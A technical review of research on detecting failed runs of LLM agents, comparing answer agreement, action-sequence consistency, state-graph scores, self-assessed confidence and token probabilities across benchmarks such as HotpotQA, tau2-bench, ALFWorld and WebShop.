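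However, the gain from voting is measured on all the questions, while the gain from withholding is measured only on those the system still answers. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) points out that withholding answers can never increase the number of correct ones. With Llama, a single run gives about 74 correct and 26 wrong answers per 100 questions. Requiring three runs to agree leaves 47 correct, 7 wrong and 46 unanswered. The system avoids about 20 wrong answers but loses 27 correct ones.

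Whether filtering is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. If a correct answer scores 1 point and no answer scores 0, the Llama filter improves the total score when a wrong answer loses more than about 1.4 points, before counting the two extra runs. For Claude, the filter removes 27 correct answers along with 11 wrong ones, so a wrong answer must lose more than about 2.5 points for filtering to help.

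An agreement score can rank answers well without improving them. In one of Sethi's tests, with the small model Qwen2.5-3B, a system reworded the prompt three times and replaced its original answer if fewer than half the rewordings reproduced it. The agreement score had an AUROC of 0.99, but every task had the same outcome as with a single sample, and the system made 4.3 times as many model calls.

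The rule for withholding an answer can be loose or strict. When at least two of three runs must agree, Llama reaches 82.2% accuracy and answers 82.5% of questions. When all five runs must agree, GPT-5 reaches 90.2% accuracy but answers only 48% of questions.

Mehta also compared the unanimity rule with a split-conformal method, which sets the agreement threshold on one group of graded questions and applies it to the rest. The two gave a similar tradeoff between accuracy and coverage, which isn't surprising, since both rank questions by agreement. The operator can also use the graded questions to estimate accuracy at a given threshold. Unanimity alone isn't enough to estimate it, as Gemini's 73.4% shows.

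When an agent is weak, a filter should also be compared with withholding every answer. Soudani and colleagues measured how often a system made the right choice, either giving a correct answer or withholding a wrong one. For their Self-Ask agent, filtering by answer agreement made the right choice on 64.2% of HotpotQA questions. The agent answered only 33% correctly, so withholding every answer would have done better, at 67%. Filtering with R²C did better than both, at 74.4%.

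### Voting on harder search tasks

Mehta found small gains from voting, but that finding does not hold for agents in general. Kook and colleagues ran five other models eight times on each question in four benchmarks and compared a majority vote with the average single run.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Gain from voting over 8 runs |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | hard questions on the open web | 3.6 to 17.8 points |
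| BrowseComp-Plus | search in a fixed set of documents | 0.7 to 10.4 points |
| GAIA | assistant tasks, mostly web search | 4.1 to 9.6 points |
| FRAMES | questions that combine Wikipedia articles | 1.7 to 3.3 points |

The largest gain from voting took Kimi-K2.5 from 35.0% to 52.8% on BrowseComp. Voting corrects so many errors on these tasks that they can't all be systematic. One plausible reason is that the open web contains many different wrong answers, while Mehta's agent searched only ten paragraphs. The number of runs also matters, but probably less, since voting over ten runs on HotpotQA gained only 4.4 points for Llama and 2.0 for Claude.

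Voting becomes less useful when the agent is rarely right. *LoHoSearch* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash on very hard search questions. A single run was correct 9.3% of the time, and at least one of 16 runs was correct on 38.3% of questions. Choosing the answer with the highest model confidence gave 24.6% accuracy, more than a plain or weighted vote. Choosing by confidence can evidently recover some correct answers that are too rare to win a vote. *BrowseConf* (2025) also found that a stricter confidence threshold improved final accuracy on BrowseComp but required more attempts.

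Combining answer agreement with self-estimated confidence gives mixed results. *ParallelMuse* (2025) compared plain votes with votes weighted by confidence. Weighting reduced accuracy on BrowseComp for three of four models, by up to 3 points, but raised it on the HLE benchmark for all four, by up to 7 points.

### Are answers a better signal than actions?

Withholding answers when runs disagree hardly helps Gemini, even though it has the best detector in the HotpotQA study. Its runs often take different routes to the same wrong answer. All three runs agree on a wrong answer for about 17 of every 100 questions, compared with 7 or 8 for the other models. Counting distinct action sequences works much better. Gemini was 86.5% accurate on the 122 questions where it used at most two sequences, a coverage of 61%, although this took ten runs instead of three.

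Mehta concludes that agreement among answers is a stronger failure signal than agreement among actions, based on a test of the second action alone. Agreement on that action across runs predicted a wrong answer with an AUROC of 0.60 for Claude, 0.58 for Gemini, 0.50 for GPT-5 and 0.49 for Llama. This is close to guessing, so a monitor would gain little by deciding at that point.

Another result in the same study suggests that early actions contain some information about failure. Llama's runs diverged by the second step on about half of the questions. Accuracy was 71.7% on those questions and 85.8% on questions where the runs diverged later. That split alone corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.6 for Llama, compared with 0.49 in the other analysis. The two analyses use different measures, and the 0.49 comes from only 100 questions, which may explain the difference.

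Mehta's finding is therefore limited to early actions. Gemini's score of 0.775 came from whole action sequences, and *GraphACM* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.811 for action consistency on three benchmarks with longer tasks.

### Question difficulty

Hard questions could cause both varied behaviour and wrong answers, so Mehta compared questions of similar difficulty, measured by the average accuracy of all four models. On the 132 easy questions, accuracy was still higher with few action sequences than with many, by 16.5 points for Gemini, 11.2 for Llama and 6.8 for GPT-5. For Claude, it was 0.5 points lower. On the 32 medium questions, accuracy was higher with few sequences for every model, but some groups had as few as six questions.

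On the 36 hard questions, the pattern reversed for three of the four models, whose agents were slightly more accurate when they varied more. This seems to be partly a scoring problem, because about 30% of the consistent answers marked wrong were correct but in a different form. Under a score based on shared words, agents using any of the four models again scored higher when they varied less, by 9 to 16 points.

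A second check used partial correlation, which measures the relationship between the number of sequences and accuracy with difficulty held constant. The correlation was −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. Mehta's claim that the relationship holds under these controls is well supported for Gemini, weakly supported for GPT-5 and Llama, and unsupported for Claude. Mehta attributes the Claude result to a ceiling effect. All of these controls use action sequences, so they don't test whether answer agreement, the signal behind three of the four best detectors, still predicts accuracy under the same controls.

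### Other tasks and newer models

Mehta also ran the four models on 50 software issues from SWE-bench Verified, five times each. The models ranked in the same order of consistency as on HotpotQA, and the number of steps varied least for Claude and most for Llama. But success was recorded for only ten of the 50 tasks, so this part measured variation, not failure detection. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) also measured only variation. It ran OpenAI's o4-mini deep research agent eight times per question. On GAIA, where the agent was 40% accurate, about 62% of the variation in its results came from differences between questions and the rest from differences between runs.

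Answer agreement may be worse at flagging failures in more consistent models. A wrong answer on which all runs agree can at best tie with a correct answer in the risk ranking, and AUROC counts a tie as half a correctly ranked pair. If a share *u* of wrong answers is unanimous, the AUROC of answer agreement therefore cannot exceed 1 − *u*/2. With 80% of wrong answers unanimous, the limit is 0.6, even if all runs agree on every correct answer.

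The evidence mostly fits this. Claude was the most consistent model on HotpotQA, and answer agreement was worst at detecting its failures. In tests on tool calls, *Proxy Confidence* (2026) found that the AUROC of answer agreement fell as unanimity rose, with a correlation of −0.96. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found a similar pattern on difficult multiple-choice science questions without tools. On 77% of the questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Agreement was more closely related to correctness for GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model with about the same accuracy. In a small check on Claude models, the rank correlation between agreement and correctness was also lower for Opus 4.7 (0.44) than for Sonnet 4.6 (0.74).

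Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that newer agents still vary between runs. On GAIA, the agents' stated confidence had not become noticeably better at separating successes from failures, and for some of the latest models it had become worse. They did not test whether answer agreement could detect failures. The HotpotQA detection results come from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and older or smaller models, all of which their makers have since replaced.

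## What does comparing the agent's actions across runs add?

On HotpotQA, Gemini often reached the same wrong answer through different actions, so counting its distinct action sequences revealed failures that comparing answers missed. Comparing actions is even more useful when a task has no short answer, such as sending an email or exchanging a lamp. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) found that the closing messages of repeated runs matched word for word less than 5% of the time, even when the runs had called the same tools in the same order. Tool calls are easier to compare because each has a fixed name and a list of named arguments.

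### Six ways to compare actions

Four hypothetical runs of the lamp exchange show what each measure detects. To keep them short, they leave out the messages to the customer.

- Run A finds the customer by name, opens her order, reads the list of lamps and calls the exchange tool.
- Run B does the same after a failed search by email address.
- Run C reads the list of lamps before it opens the order.
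- Run D makes the same calls as run A but orders the wrong lamp.

The crudest measure is the number of distinct action sequences, which Mehta used on HotpotQA. Runs A and B differ by only one inserted step, but they count as two sequences, just as two runs with nothing in common would. A related measure is the entropy over groups of identical sequences, adapted from a method that *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) applied to single tool calls. It also treats runs that differ by one extra step as entirely different.

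First-action match is the fraction of extra runs that begin with the same type of action as the reference run. The comparison is fair because every run starts in the same situation, but it uses very little of each run. Bouchard and Chauhan found that first-action match was mostly near chance at detecting failed tasks on τ²-bench, where the first action is usually a message to the customer.

The overlap of action sets covers the whole run. It is the number of action types that both runs used, divided by the number that at least one of them used. Runs A and B share four of five types, so they score 0.8. Runs A and C used the same types, so they score 1, because order and repetition don't affect the score.

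Comparing action frequencies takes repetition into account. If p and q are the shares of each action type in two runs, and H is entropy in bits, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

JSD = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

The divergence is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the runs have no action type in common. For example, suppose run A uses each of four types a quarter of the time, and run B uses those four and one more, each a fifth of the time. The divergence is 2.27 − (2 + 2.32)/2, or 0.11, and the consistency score is 1 − 0.11 = 0.89.

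Edit distance also takes order into account. It is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one sequence into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer sequence and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score. Run A needs one insertion to become run B, so their similarity is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. Run A needs two replacements to become run C, so their similarity is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Yagubyan averages this score over all pairs of runs and calls it tool-sequence similarity.

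The most detailed measure, argument consistency, compares the arguments the agent gave each tool. Yagubyan lines up the calls by step number. The score at each step is the number of argument values the two calls share, divided by the number that appear in at least one call. Suppose the exchange tool takes four arguments and runs A and D differ only in the new item. They share three of five values at the exchange step and all values at the other three steps, so their average score is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.6)/4 = 0.9.

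| Compared with run A | Same sequence? | First action | Action set | Frequencies | Edit distance | Arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run B (extra failed search) | no | 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Run C (different order) | no | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Run D (wrong lamp) | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 |

Runs B and C could both end with the correct lamp, while run D fails. Yet run D is the most similar to run A on every measure and differs from it only in its arguments. Argument consistency also makes run B look too different from run A. Run B contains every argument in run A, but it scores 0 because the failed search shifts every later call by one place.

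Rabanser and colleagues applied the frequency and edit-distance measures to agents built on 15 models and found that the agents repeated their mix of actions more reliably than the order of those actions. For any two runs, the frequency score can never be lower than the edit-distance score, so only the size of the gap is evidence about the agents.

### Tool sequences and correct results

Yagubyan tested whether agents that act more consistently are also correct more often. The benchmark had 19 office tasks, such as looking up Alice's email address and telling her that a meeting had moved. Its ten simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, attempted each task ten times at temperature 1, which produced 1,140 traces.

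Tool-sequence similarity averaged 0.87 and argument consistency averaged 0.69. When tool-sequence similarity was high, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was low. Correctness had a correlation of 0.32 with tool-sequence similarity but only 0.12 with argument consistency, which was not statistically significant. Yagubyan concludes that variation in arguments is benign.

Both results come partly from the grading rules. A run had to call every required tool to pass. If some runs skipped one, those runs failed, and tool-sequence similarity usually fell too. Arguments only had to match loose patterns, such as an address beginning with "alice@" and a message containing "3pm", so most differences in wording could not cause a failure. For the vague request "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", any call to the calendar tool was acceptable.

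The 29-point gap may also be overstated. The text describes a split at the median, but a chart gives almost the same percentages for the top and bottom thirds. If the figures come from thirds, they leave out the middle group, where 77% of runs were correct.

The correlation of 0.12 for arguments is a rough estimate. By a standard approximation, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.3, so arguments could be almost as closely related to correctness as tool sequences are.

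Yagubyan also found that 60% of differences between runs began in the first two steps, and recommends a monitor that checks only the first two tool calls. But the easy tasks averaged 1.9 calls and the hard ones 3.0, so two calls made up most of a typical run, and the advice is unlikely to carry over to longer tasks. Agreement on the second action was close to useless on HotpotQA, and *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that measures of uncertainty, including consistency, were poor predictors of failure when taken partway through long research tasks. Agents often abandoned one line of search and began another, so early uncertainty did not mean that the run would fail.

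### Comparing actions taken in the same state

Edit distance can handle an inserted step but doesn't show whether the agent faced the same situation in both runs. An agent that has found the right lamp should act differently from one still looking for it. *GraphACM* therefore compares only actions that the agent took in the same state. The method has five steps.

1. Run the agent ten times from the same starting point.
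2. Describe the state before each action. In ALFWorld, the state includes the agent's location, what it sees and holds, the available commands and the objects it has moved. In WebShop, it includes the current page, the selected options and the product pages already opened.
3. Merge identical states from different runs into one node of a graph. Each action becomes an arrow from one node to the next.
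4. At each node, measure how often pairs of runs chose the same action.
5. Add up these scores, giving more weight to states that more runs visited.

The agreement at state v is

S_v = (1 / C(n_v, 2)) Σ_{i<j} 1[a_i(v) = a_j(v)]

Here n_v is the number of runs that visited the state, C(n_v, 2) is the number of pairs among them, and a_i(v) is the action that run i took there. Two actions match only if they have the same name and arguments. If a run returns to a state, only its last action there counts. A state that only one run visited gets a score of 0.

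The score for the whole task is

S_G = (1 / (k T̄)) Σ_v n_v S_v

where k is the number of runs and T̄ is their average length, so k T̄ is the total number of actions. The uncertainty score is 1 − S_G.

In one ALFWorld task from the paper, the agent must put a saltshaker on a cabinet. Ten runs took 60 actions in total, and merging reduced them to 11 states. At the start, five runs looked around and five went straight to the first countertop. Ten runs form 45 pairs. Each group of five contains 10 matching pairs, so 20 of the 45 pairs agree and S_v is 0.44. The starting state adds 10 × 0.44, or 4.4, to a sum whose maximum is 60.

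Agreement was 0.60 after the agent looked around, which fits a split of four runs to one, and 0.80 at the first countertop, which fits nine to one. From the second countertop onwards, all the runs took the same actions. All ten succeeded, so the early disagreement was only about where to search first.

Merging states also solves the problem with run B in the lamp example. If the failed email search leaves the state unchanged, run B is still in its starting state when it searches by name, and only that second search counts. Runs A and B then agree in all four states, and S_G is (4 × 2)/9, or 0.89. For runs A and D, which differ only in the lamp they order, S_G is (3 × 2)/8, or 0.75.

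The method depends on a suitable description of the state. In AppWorld, the state includes the read calls the apps have answered so far, so one extra lookup puts a run in a separate state until other runs make the same lookup. Anyone using the method in another environment has to decide which differences matter there.

The score also falls when runs repeat states. Suppose ten runs repeat the same loop through five states until each reaches a limit of 50 actions. They agree perfectly, but each run counts only once per state, so S_G is (5 × 10)/500, or 0.1. This may help detect failures, since an agent stuck in a loop is probably failing, but it means a low score does not always come from disagreement.

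### How well the graph score predicts success

*GraphACM* tested the score on 134 ALFWorld tasks, 168 AppWorld tasks and 200 WebShop tasks. Three models attempted each task ten times at temperature 1. The table compares the AUROC of the graph score with those of argument consistency, which performed best on average among the earlier action measures, and the agent's own assessment of whether its run succeeded.

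| Benchmark | Model | Graph score | Argument consistency | Self-assessed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.907 | 0.730 | 0.829 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.962 | 0.728 | 0.853 |
| ALFWorld | Gemma-4-31B | 0.922 | 0.777 | 0.890 |
| AppWorld | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.857 | 0.819 | 0.791 |
| AppWorld | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.883 | 0.888 | 0.873 |
| AppWorld | Gemma-4-31B | 0.754 | 0.704 | 0.727 |
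| WebShop | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.718 | 0.683 | 0.633 |
| WebShop | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.636 | 0.611 | 0.667 |
| WebShop | Gemma-4-31B | 0.664 | 0.618 | 0.660 |
| Average | | 0.811 | 0.729 | 0.769 |

The 95% interval for the average graph score is 0.79 to 0.84, which is above the interval for argument consistency (0.70 to 0.76) and overlaps slightly with the one for self-assessed confidence (0.74 to 0.80). Much of the advantage comes from ALFWorld. On the other two benchmarks, the averages are 0.75 for the graph score, 0.73 for self-assessed confidence and 0.72 for argument consistency.

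Which of the simpler measures works best depends on the benchmark. These are the average AUROCs over the three models.

| Measure | ALFWorld | AppWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct sequences | 0.754 | 0.504 | 0.637 |
| Overlap of action sets | 0.727 | 0.812 | 0.500 |
| Action frequencies | 0.598 | 0.758 | 0.605 |
| Tool-sequence similarity | 0.657 | 0.817 | 0.548 |
| Argument consistency | 0.745 | 0.804 | 0.637 |
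| Graph score | 0.930 | 0.831 | 0.673 |

Counting distinct sequences is no better than guessing on AppWorld. Runs averaged 16 to 28 steps, depending on the model, so almost every run probably had a unique sequence. On WebShop, the overlap of action sets scores exactly 0.5 for every model, presumably because all runs use the same few types of action. On AppWorld, the graph score is only 0.014 higher than tool-sequence similarity, which needs no description of the state.

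The large advantage on ALFWorld may partly reflect the length of the runs. Failed tasks there took an average of 46 to 48 steps, close to the limit of 50, while successful ones took 15 to 23. Long runs tend to revisit states or reach states that no other run visits, and both lower the graph score. A detector that flagged long runs might do nearly as well and would need only one run per task. *GraphACM* did not test run length as a baseline.

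The graph score, self-assessed confidence and three of the five simpler measures all perform worst on WebShop. Its runs are short and follow a fixed pattern of searching, opening a product, selecting options and buying. An agent can follow that pattern every time and still buy the wrong product. On some tasks, the runs were highly consistent but none succeeded. The rank correlation between the graph score and the success rate was 0.25 to 0.40 on WebShop, compared with 0.57 to 0.74 on AppWorld and 0.80 to 0.83 on ALFWorld.

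To test the effect of using fewer runs, the researchers repeatedly drew two, four, six or eight of the ten recorded runs at random. The graph score generally did better than the other consistency measures at each number of runs. Ten runs with GPT-5.4-mini cost about $0.49 per task, judging from the total API budget, and using fewer runs would reduce that cost.

*GraphACM* labels a task as successful if at least five of its ten runs succeed, and predicts that label from one score for the whole task. These AUROCs therefore don't measure how well the score detects individual failed runs. If six runs succeed and four fail, the task counts as a success, and the score cannot show which four failed.

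The study also has no final-answer baseline. All its consistency measures compare actions, and none compares only the products bought on WebShop or the final databases on AppWorld. The study therefore shows that matching states improves on earlier action measures, but it doesn't show that actions reveal failures that comparing results would miss. Bouchard and Chauhan did compare actions with judged outcomes, and the overlap of action sets was among their strongest consistency measures.

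### Agreement on the next action

A less compute-intensive way to compare actions in the same state is to pause a single run and sample its next action several times. *Don't Overthink It* (Sethi, 2026) tested this with Qwen 2.5 3B on 30 tasks in a simple household simulator. At each step, the system sampled two actions, and if they differed it sampled more, up to a limit of four or eight. It then carried out the most common action.

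Steps with agreement of at least 0.8 were more common in tasks that eventually succeeded, while steps with agreement below 0.4 occurred mainly in tasks that failed. However, choosing the most common action did not help, as the agent solved 36.7% of tasks whether it took one, four or eight samples per step. This evidence is weak because it comes from one small model and 30 tasks. The similar test by Bouchard and Chauhan also found only a weak signal.

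### Do differences in arguments matter?

Yagubyan's conclusion that argument differences are harmless conflicts with the results in *GraphACM*. The graph score's average AUROC fell from 0.811 to 0.794 when it ignored arguments and compared only action names. Yagubyan's argument consistency measure also had a higher average AUROC in that study (0.729) than his tool-sequence similarity measure (0.674), although only tool-sequence similarity had predicted correctness on the office tasks.

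The benefit of comparing arguments as well as action names depends partly on how well the names alone distinguish what the agent did. In ALFWorld, "go to" made up 41% to 60% of all steps, and only the argument shows where the agent went. Ignoring arguments lowered the average AUROC from 0.930 to 0.879. AppWorld agents called 173 to 227 different functions, whose names distinguish most operations. Ignoring arguments raised the average slightly on AppWorld, from 0.831 to 0.837, and made almost no difference on WebShop.

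The kind of argument probably matters too. Yagubyan's tasks included many search queries and email texts, which an agent can word in several acceptable ways. The lamp exchange failed because of one item number, and any change to an item number changes the result. Yagubyan's grading accepted most variation in wording, while ALFWorld and WebShop check the outcome.

How a detector matches arguments can also affect its score. Ye and colleagues sampled ten function calls for each request in a benchmark of single-turn tasks and measured the entropy of the calls across eight models. Treating calls as equal when they differed only in argument order improved the average AUROC on eight of ten sets of tasks. On the four main task types combined, the average rose from 0.72 to 0.74. Grouping the calls with a natural language inference model, as researchers do for free text, worked much worse than comparing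 them as exact strings.

A detector could therefore require exact matches for item numbers, recipients and amounts, but compare search queries and messages by meaning. Neither Yagubyan nor *GraphACM* tested this combination. In the lamp task, it would separate run D from run A without penalising a run that differed only in the wording of its closing email.

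## Which signal does best when all are tested on the same tool-use tasks?

*GraphACM* compared action measures with the agent's own confidence, but not with agreement on results. Bouchard and Chauhan tested all three, along with token probabilities, on the same runs. Their study is the most direct comparison of these signals, although it has too few tasks to confirm many of the differences it found.

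### Five kinds of score

Five models attempted 478 tasks: the 200 multi-turn tasks of BFCL-v4 and the 114 retail, 50 airline and 114 telecom tasks of τ²-bench. The models were GPT-4o mini, gpt-oss-20b, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3. Each model ran every task once at temperature 0, as the reference run, and three more times at 0.7. The AUROCs measure how well each detector predicted whether the reference run succeeded, whereas those in *GraphACM* measure how well detectors predicted the majority outcome of ten runs.

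The scores fall into five families.

- Action consistency compares the types of action in the reference run with those in the extra runs. It has four versions: first-action match, overlap of action sets, action frequencies and edit distance. All four ignore arguments.
- Judged outcome agreement is TER, the share of extra runs that a judge model considers equivalent to the reference run.
- Final-message agreement is NCP, which looks for contradictions between closing messages.
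- Self-assessment shows the model the transcript of the reference run up to its last action, along with the tools and the company's policy, and asks whether the task succeeded. One version, P(True), takes the probability of the word "true". The other asks for a yes or no and the probability that this guess is right.
- Token probability uses the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its own actions.

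The agents wrote their actions as plain text because a provider's tool-calling interface may not return comparable token probabilities. To check the effect of this choice, Bouchard and Chauhan repeated the retail tasks with GPT-4o mini and the tool-calling interface. The agent solved 40.4% of tasks, compared with 36.8% using plain text, a difference that chance could explain. The AUROC of judged outcome agreement barely changed, from 0.759 to 0.761, while that of final-message agreement fell from 0.762 to 0.716.

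### The averages and what they cost

| Family | Versions | Extra agent runs | Extra model calls | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action consistency | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Self-assessment | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Judged outcome agreement | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0.686 | 0.868 |
| Token probability | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| Final-message agreement | 1 | 3 | 6, to a small classifier | 0.603 | 0.832 |

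The averages cover 20 combinations of model and dataset. For each combination, they use whichever version in the family scored highest, which favours families with more versions. An operator would need graded runs to choose the best version this way.

Using the same version of each score for all 20 combinations lowers the average to about 0.66 for the overlap of action sets and about 0.64 for P(True). Judged outcome agreement has only one version, so its 0.686 doesn't benefit from choosing among versions. It is probably the best single score of the three, but by a small margin.

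For the 15 combinations from τ²-bench, we can also compare these scores with simple counts. Bouchard and Chauhan counted the turns and tool calls in each reference run and treated longer runs as riskier.

| Score, using the same version throughout | Average AUROC on τ²-bench |
|---|---|
| Judged outcome agreement | 0.68 |
| Number of turns | 0.66 |
| Overlap of action sets | 0.64 |
| Number of tool calls | 0.63 |
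| P(True) | 0.59 |
| First-action match | 0.54 |
| Best token-probability score | 0.53 |

Counting turns needs only one run and no extra model calls, yet it does almost as well as comparing the outcomes of four runs. But its performance varies widely between agents, with AUROCs from 0.40 to 0.83 on telecom alone. Bouchard and Chauhan did not combine turn counts with the other scores, so their results don't show how much agreement between runs improves detection once the turn count is known.

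The individual results are also imprecise. Eight of the 20 combinations have fewer than 20 successes or fewer than 20 failures, and their 95% intervals typically extend about 0.17 either side of the estimate, compared with about 0.10 for the other 12. Those eight include four of the five airline combinations. The best score for each combination beats chance in 18 of the 20, but choosing the best score after seeing the results makes that easier.

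The differences in AUROC are small, so the compute each method needs matters more. Self-assessment needs one extra call, while the comparison methods need three more complete runs. Bouchard and Chauhan therefore recommend starting with self-assessment and using repeated runs when the stakes justify the extra compute or the runs already exist.

### When outcomes or actions work better

Judged outcome agreement did best with Qwen3.5-9B on the airline tasks, scoring 0.868. Final-message agreement also did well there, at 0.832, but the overlap of action sets scored only 0.55. Apparently the agent used similar tools whether it succeeded or failed, but did different things with them. The 0.868 is based on only 13 failed runs, and its interval is 0.73 to 0.98.

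With gpt-oss-20b on the same tasks, the order was reversed. Action-set overlap scored 0.819, and judged outcome agreement scored about 0.66. Action-set overlap also had the highest score in the action family, 0.849 for MiniMax-M3 on telecom. No version of either family was best in every case.

The choice of judge does not seem to explain the airline results. The judge's labels mostly matched the database checks where those checks could settle the question. When Bouchard and Chauhan replaced the judge with a larger model, the airline AUROCs changed by 0.02 on average and by at most 0.06. The AUROC of 0.868 rose to 0.894.

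Judged outcome agreement did worst with GPT-4o mini on telecom, where its AUROC was 0.342. The agent solved only 11% of those tasks. Across τ²-bench, the judge found two successful runs equivalent 95% of the time, a success and a failure 22% of the time, and two failures 40% of the time. Suppose the agent has the same 11% chance of success on every task. A successful reference run then matches an extra run with probability

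0.11 × 0.95 + 0.89 × 0.22 = 0.30

and a failed one with probability

0.11 × 0.22 + 0.89 × 0.40 = 0.38.

The failed runs look more consistent because most of the runs they are compared with also failed. With a 74% chance of success, like that of Qwen3.5-9B on airline, the two probabilities are 0.76 and 0.27, so successful runs look more consistent. Below a success rate of about 20%, failed runs do. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it shows why agreement can mislead when an agent usually fails. Self-assessment doesn't depend on other runs, and P(True) scored 0.852 on the same telecom runs.

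On the airline tasks, the best score from repeated runs beat the best self-assessment score for all five models, by 0.08 to 0.44. Only Qwen3.5-9B's gap was clearly larger than chance would produce (interval 0.24 to 0.61).

### Why one action is not enough

First-action match remained weak even with more runs. Its average AUROC on τ²-bench rose only from 0.52 with one extra run to 0.54 with three.

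When Bouchard and Chauhan sampled only the next action at each point of recorded runs, the AUROC was at most 0.588 for GPT-4o mini on the airline tasks. The sampled action had the same name as the recorded one 92% of the time on average, which left little variation to separate successes from failures. Comparing the outcomes of complete runs gave an AUROC of 0.647 for the same agent and tasks, but with only 12 successful runs, the difference could be due to chance.

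### Token probabilities can point the wrong way

A token-probability score requires two choices: how to score one action, and how to combine the actions of a run. If an action has L tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_L, its sequence probability is

SP = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L

and its length-adjusted probability is SP^(1/L). If every token has probability 0.9, an action of 10 tokens has an SP of 0.35 and one of 40 tokens has an SP of 0.015, while the length-adjusted probability is 0.9 for both. SP therefore penalises long messages. Bouchard and Chauhan also tested a score based on how strongly the model favoured one token over its closest competitors. They combined the scores of a run by taking the first, the last, the lowest or the average.

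How the scores for individual actions are combined can reverse the result. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecom, the average SP had an AUROC of 0.725, the highest in the family, but the SP of the first action had an AUROC of 0.228. The result can also reverse between sets of tasks. For GPT-4o mini, the lowest length-adjusted probability had an AUROC of 0.72 on retail and 0.24 on telecom.

Run length may explain the GPT-4o mini reversal. The lowest of many values tends to be lower than the lowest of a few, so this score partly measures how many turns a run took. GPT-4o mini's successful runs were shorter than its failed ones on retail (an average of 11.1 turns against 15.7) but longer on telecom (16.1 against 14.1). Bouchard and Chauhan did not test this explanation.

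Of the 240 token-probability results, 91 were below 0.5. Many of these could be due to chance, but in 21 cases the whole interval was below 0.5, and 15 of those were on telecom. A score that reliably points the wrong way would still be useful if reversed, but an operator needs graded runs from the same agent and domain to know when to reverse it.

More elaborate weighting did not help. The researchers adapted SAUP, which gives uncertain steps more weight in certain situations, such as when the run has drifted away from the task. The best version averaged 0.434 on τ²-bench. They lacked the training labels and separate reasoning steps that the original uses, so this result does not show how well the original SAUP would perform.

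Token probabilities did better in *UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025). On AgentBench-OS, a benchmark in which an agent carries out tasks on a Linux system, perplexity (the inverse of the length-adjusted probability) had an average AUROC of 0.715 over five models. On StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several reasoning steps, its AUROC was 0.575.

Their own method, UProp, adds the uncertainty that a decision inherits from earlier ones. For decision y_t at step t of task x, the total uncertainty is

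H(y_t | x) = H(y_t | y₁, …, y_{t−1}, x) + inherited uncertainty

where the first term is the entropy that remains once the earlier decisions are fixed. To estimate the inherited part, UProp samples alternatives to each earlier decision and measures how far they differ from the one the agent took. If the alternatives are nearly identical, the step passes on little uncertainty. UProp reached 0.771 on AgentBench-OS and 0.628 on StrategyQA. Leaving out the inherited part lowered its AUROC on AgentBench-OS by 0.04 to 0.07, depending on the model.

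However, Duan and colleagues averaged every score, including perplexity, over ten runs, with ten sampled decisions at each step. So their results don't show that the probabilities from a single run, which require no extra computation, are reliable.

### Why does self-assessment work on some tasks and fail on others?

The evidence on self-assessment seems contradictory. Self-assessment came second among the five families on tool-use tasks, and in *GraphACM* its average of 0.769 was higher than that of any earlier action measure. But on HotpotQA, Mehta found that it performed about as well as guessing.

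Other studies support both sides. At each step of 300 HotpotQA runs, Lin and colleagues asked an agent built on Qwen2.5-32B how likely its final answer was to be correct. Its estimates had an AUROC of 0.591, compared with 0.562 for a baseline that used only the step number. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested small search agents with 3 to 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA and SimpleQA-verified, a set of short factual questions.

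Using tools does not guarantee good self-assessment either. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems. A new agent built on the same model then read the finished code and estimated the chance that it was correct. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73%, but only 35% of the solutions worked. The estimates also did a poor job of ranking correct solutions above incorrect ones. Overconfidence alone would not explain this, because subtracting the same amount from every estimate leaves the ranking, and therefore AUROC, unchanged.

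| Study | Tasks | What the model gave | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchard and Chauhan | BFCL-v4 | P(True) | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| Bouchard and Chauhan | telecom | P(True) | 0.61 to 0.85 |
| Bouchard and Chauhan | retail | P(True) | 0.59 to 0.71 |
| Bouchard and Chauhan | airline | P(True) | 0.23 to 0.66 |
| *GraphACM* | ALFWorld | yes or no, with a probability | 0.83 to 0.89 |
| *GraphACM* | AppWorld | yes or no, with a probability | 0.73 to 0.87 |
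| *GraphACM* | WebShop | yes or no, with a probability | 0.63 to 0.67 |
| Kaddour and colleagues | SWE-bench Pro | probability of success | 0.51 to 0.58 |
| Mehta | HotpotQA | rating from 0 to 100 | 0.48 to 0.55 |
| Lin and colleagues | HotpotQA | probability of success | 0.59 |
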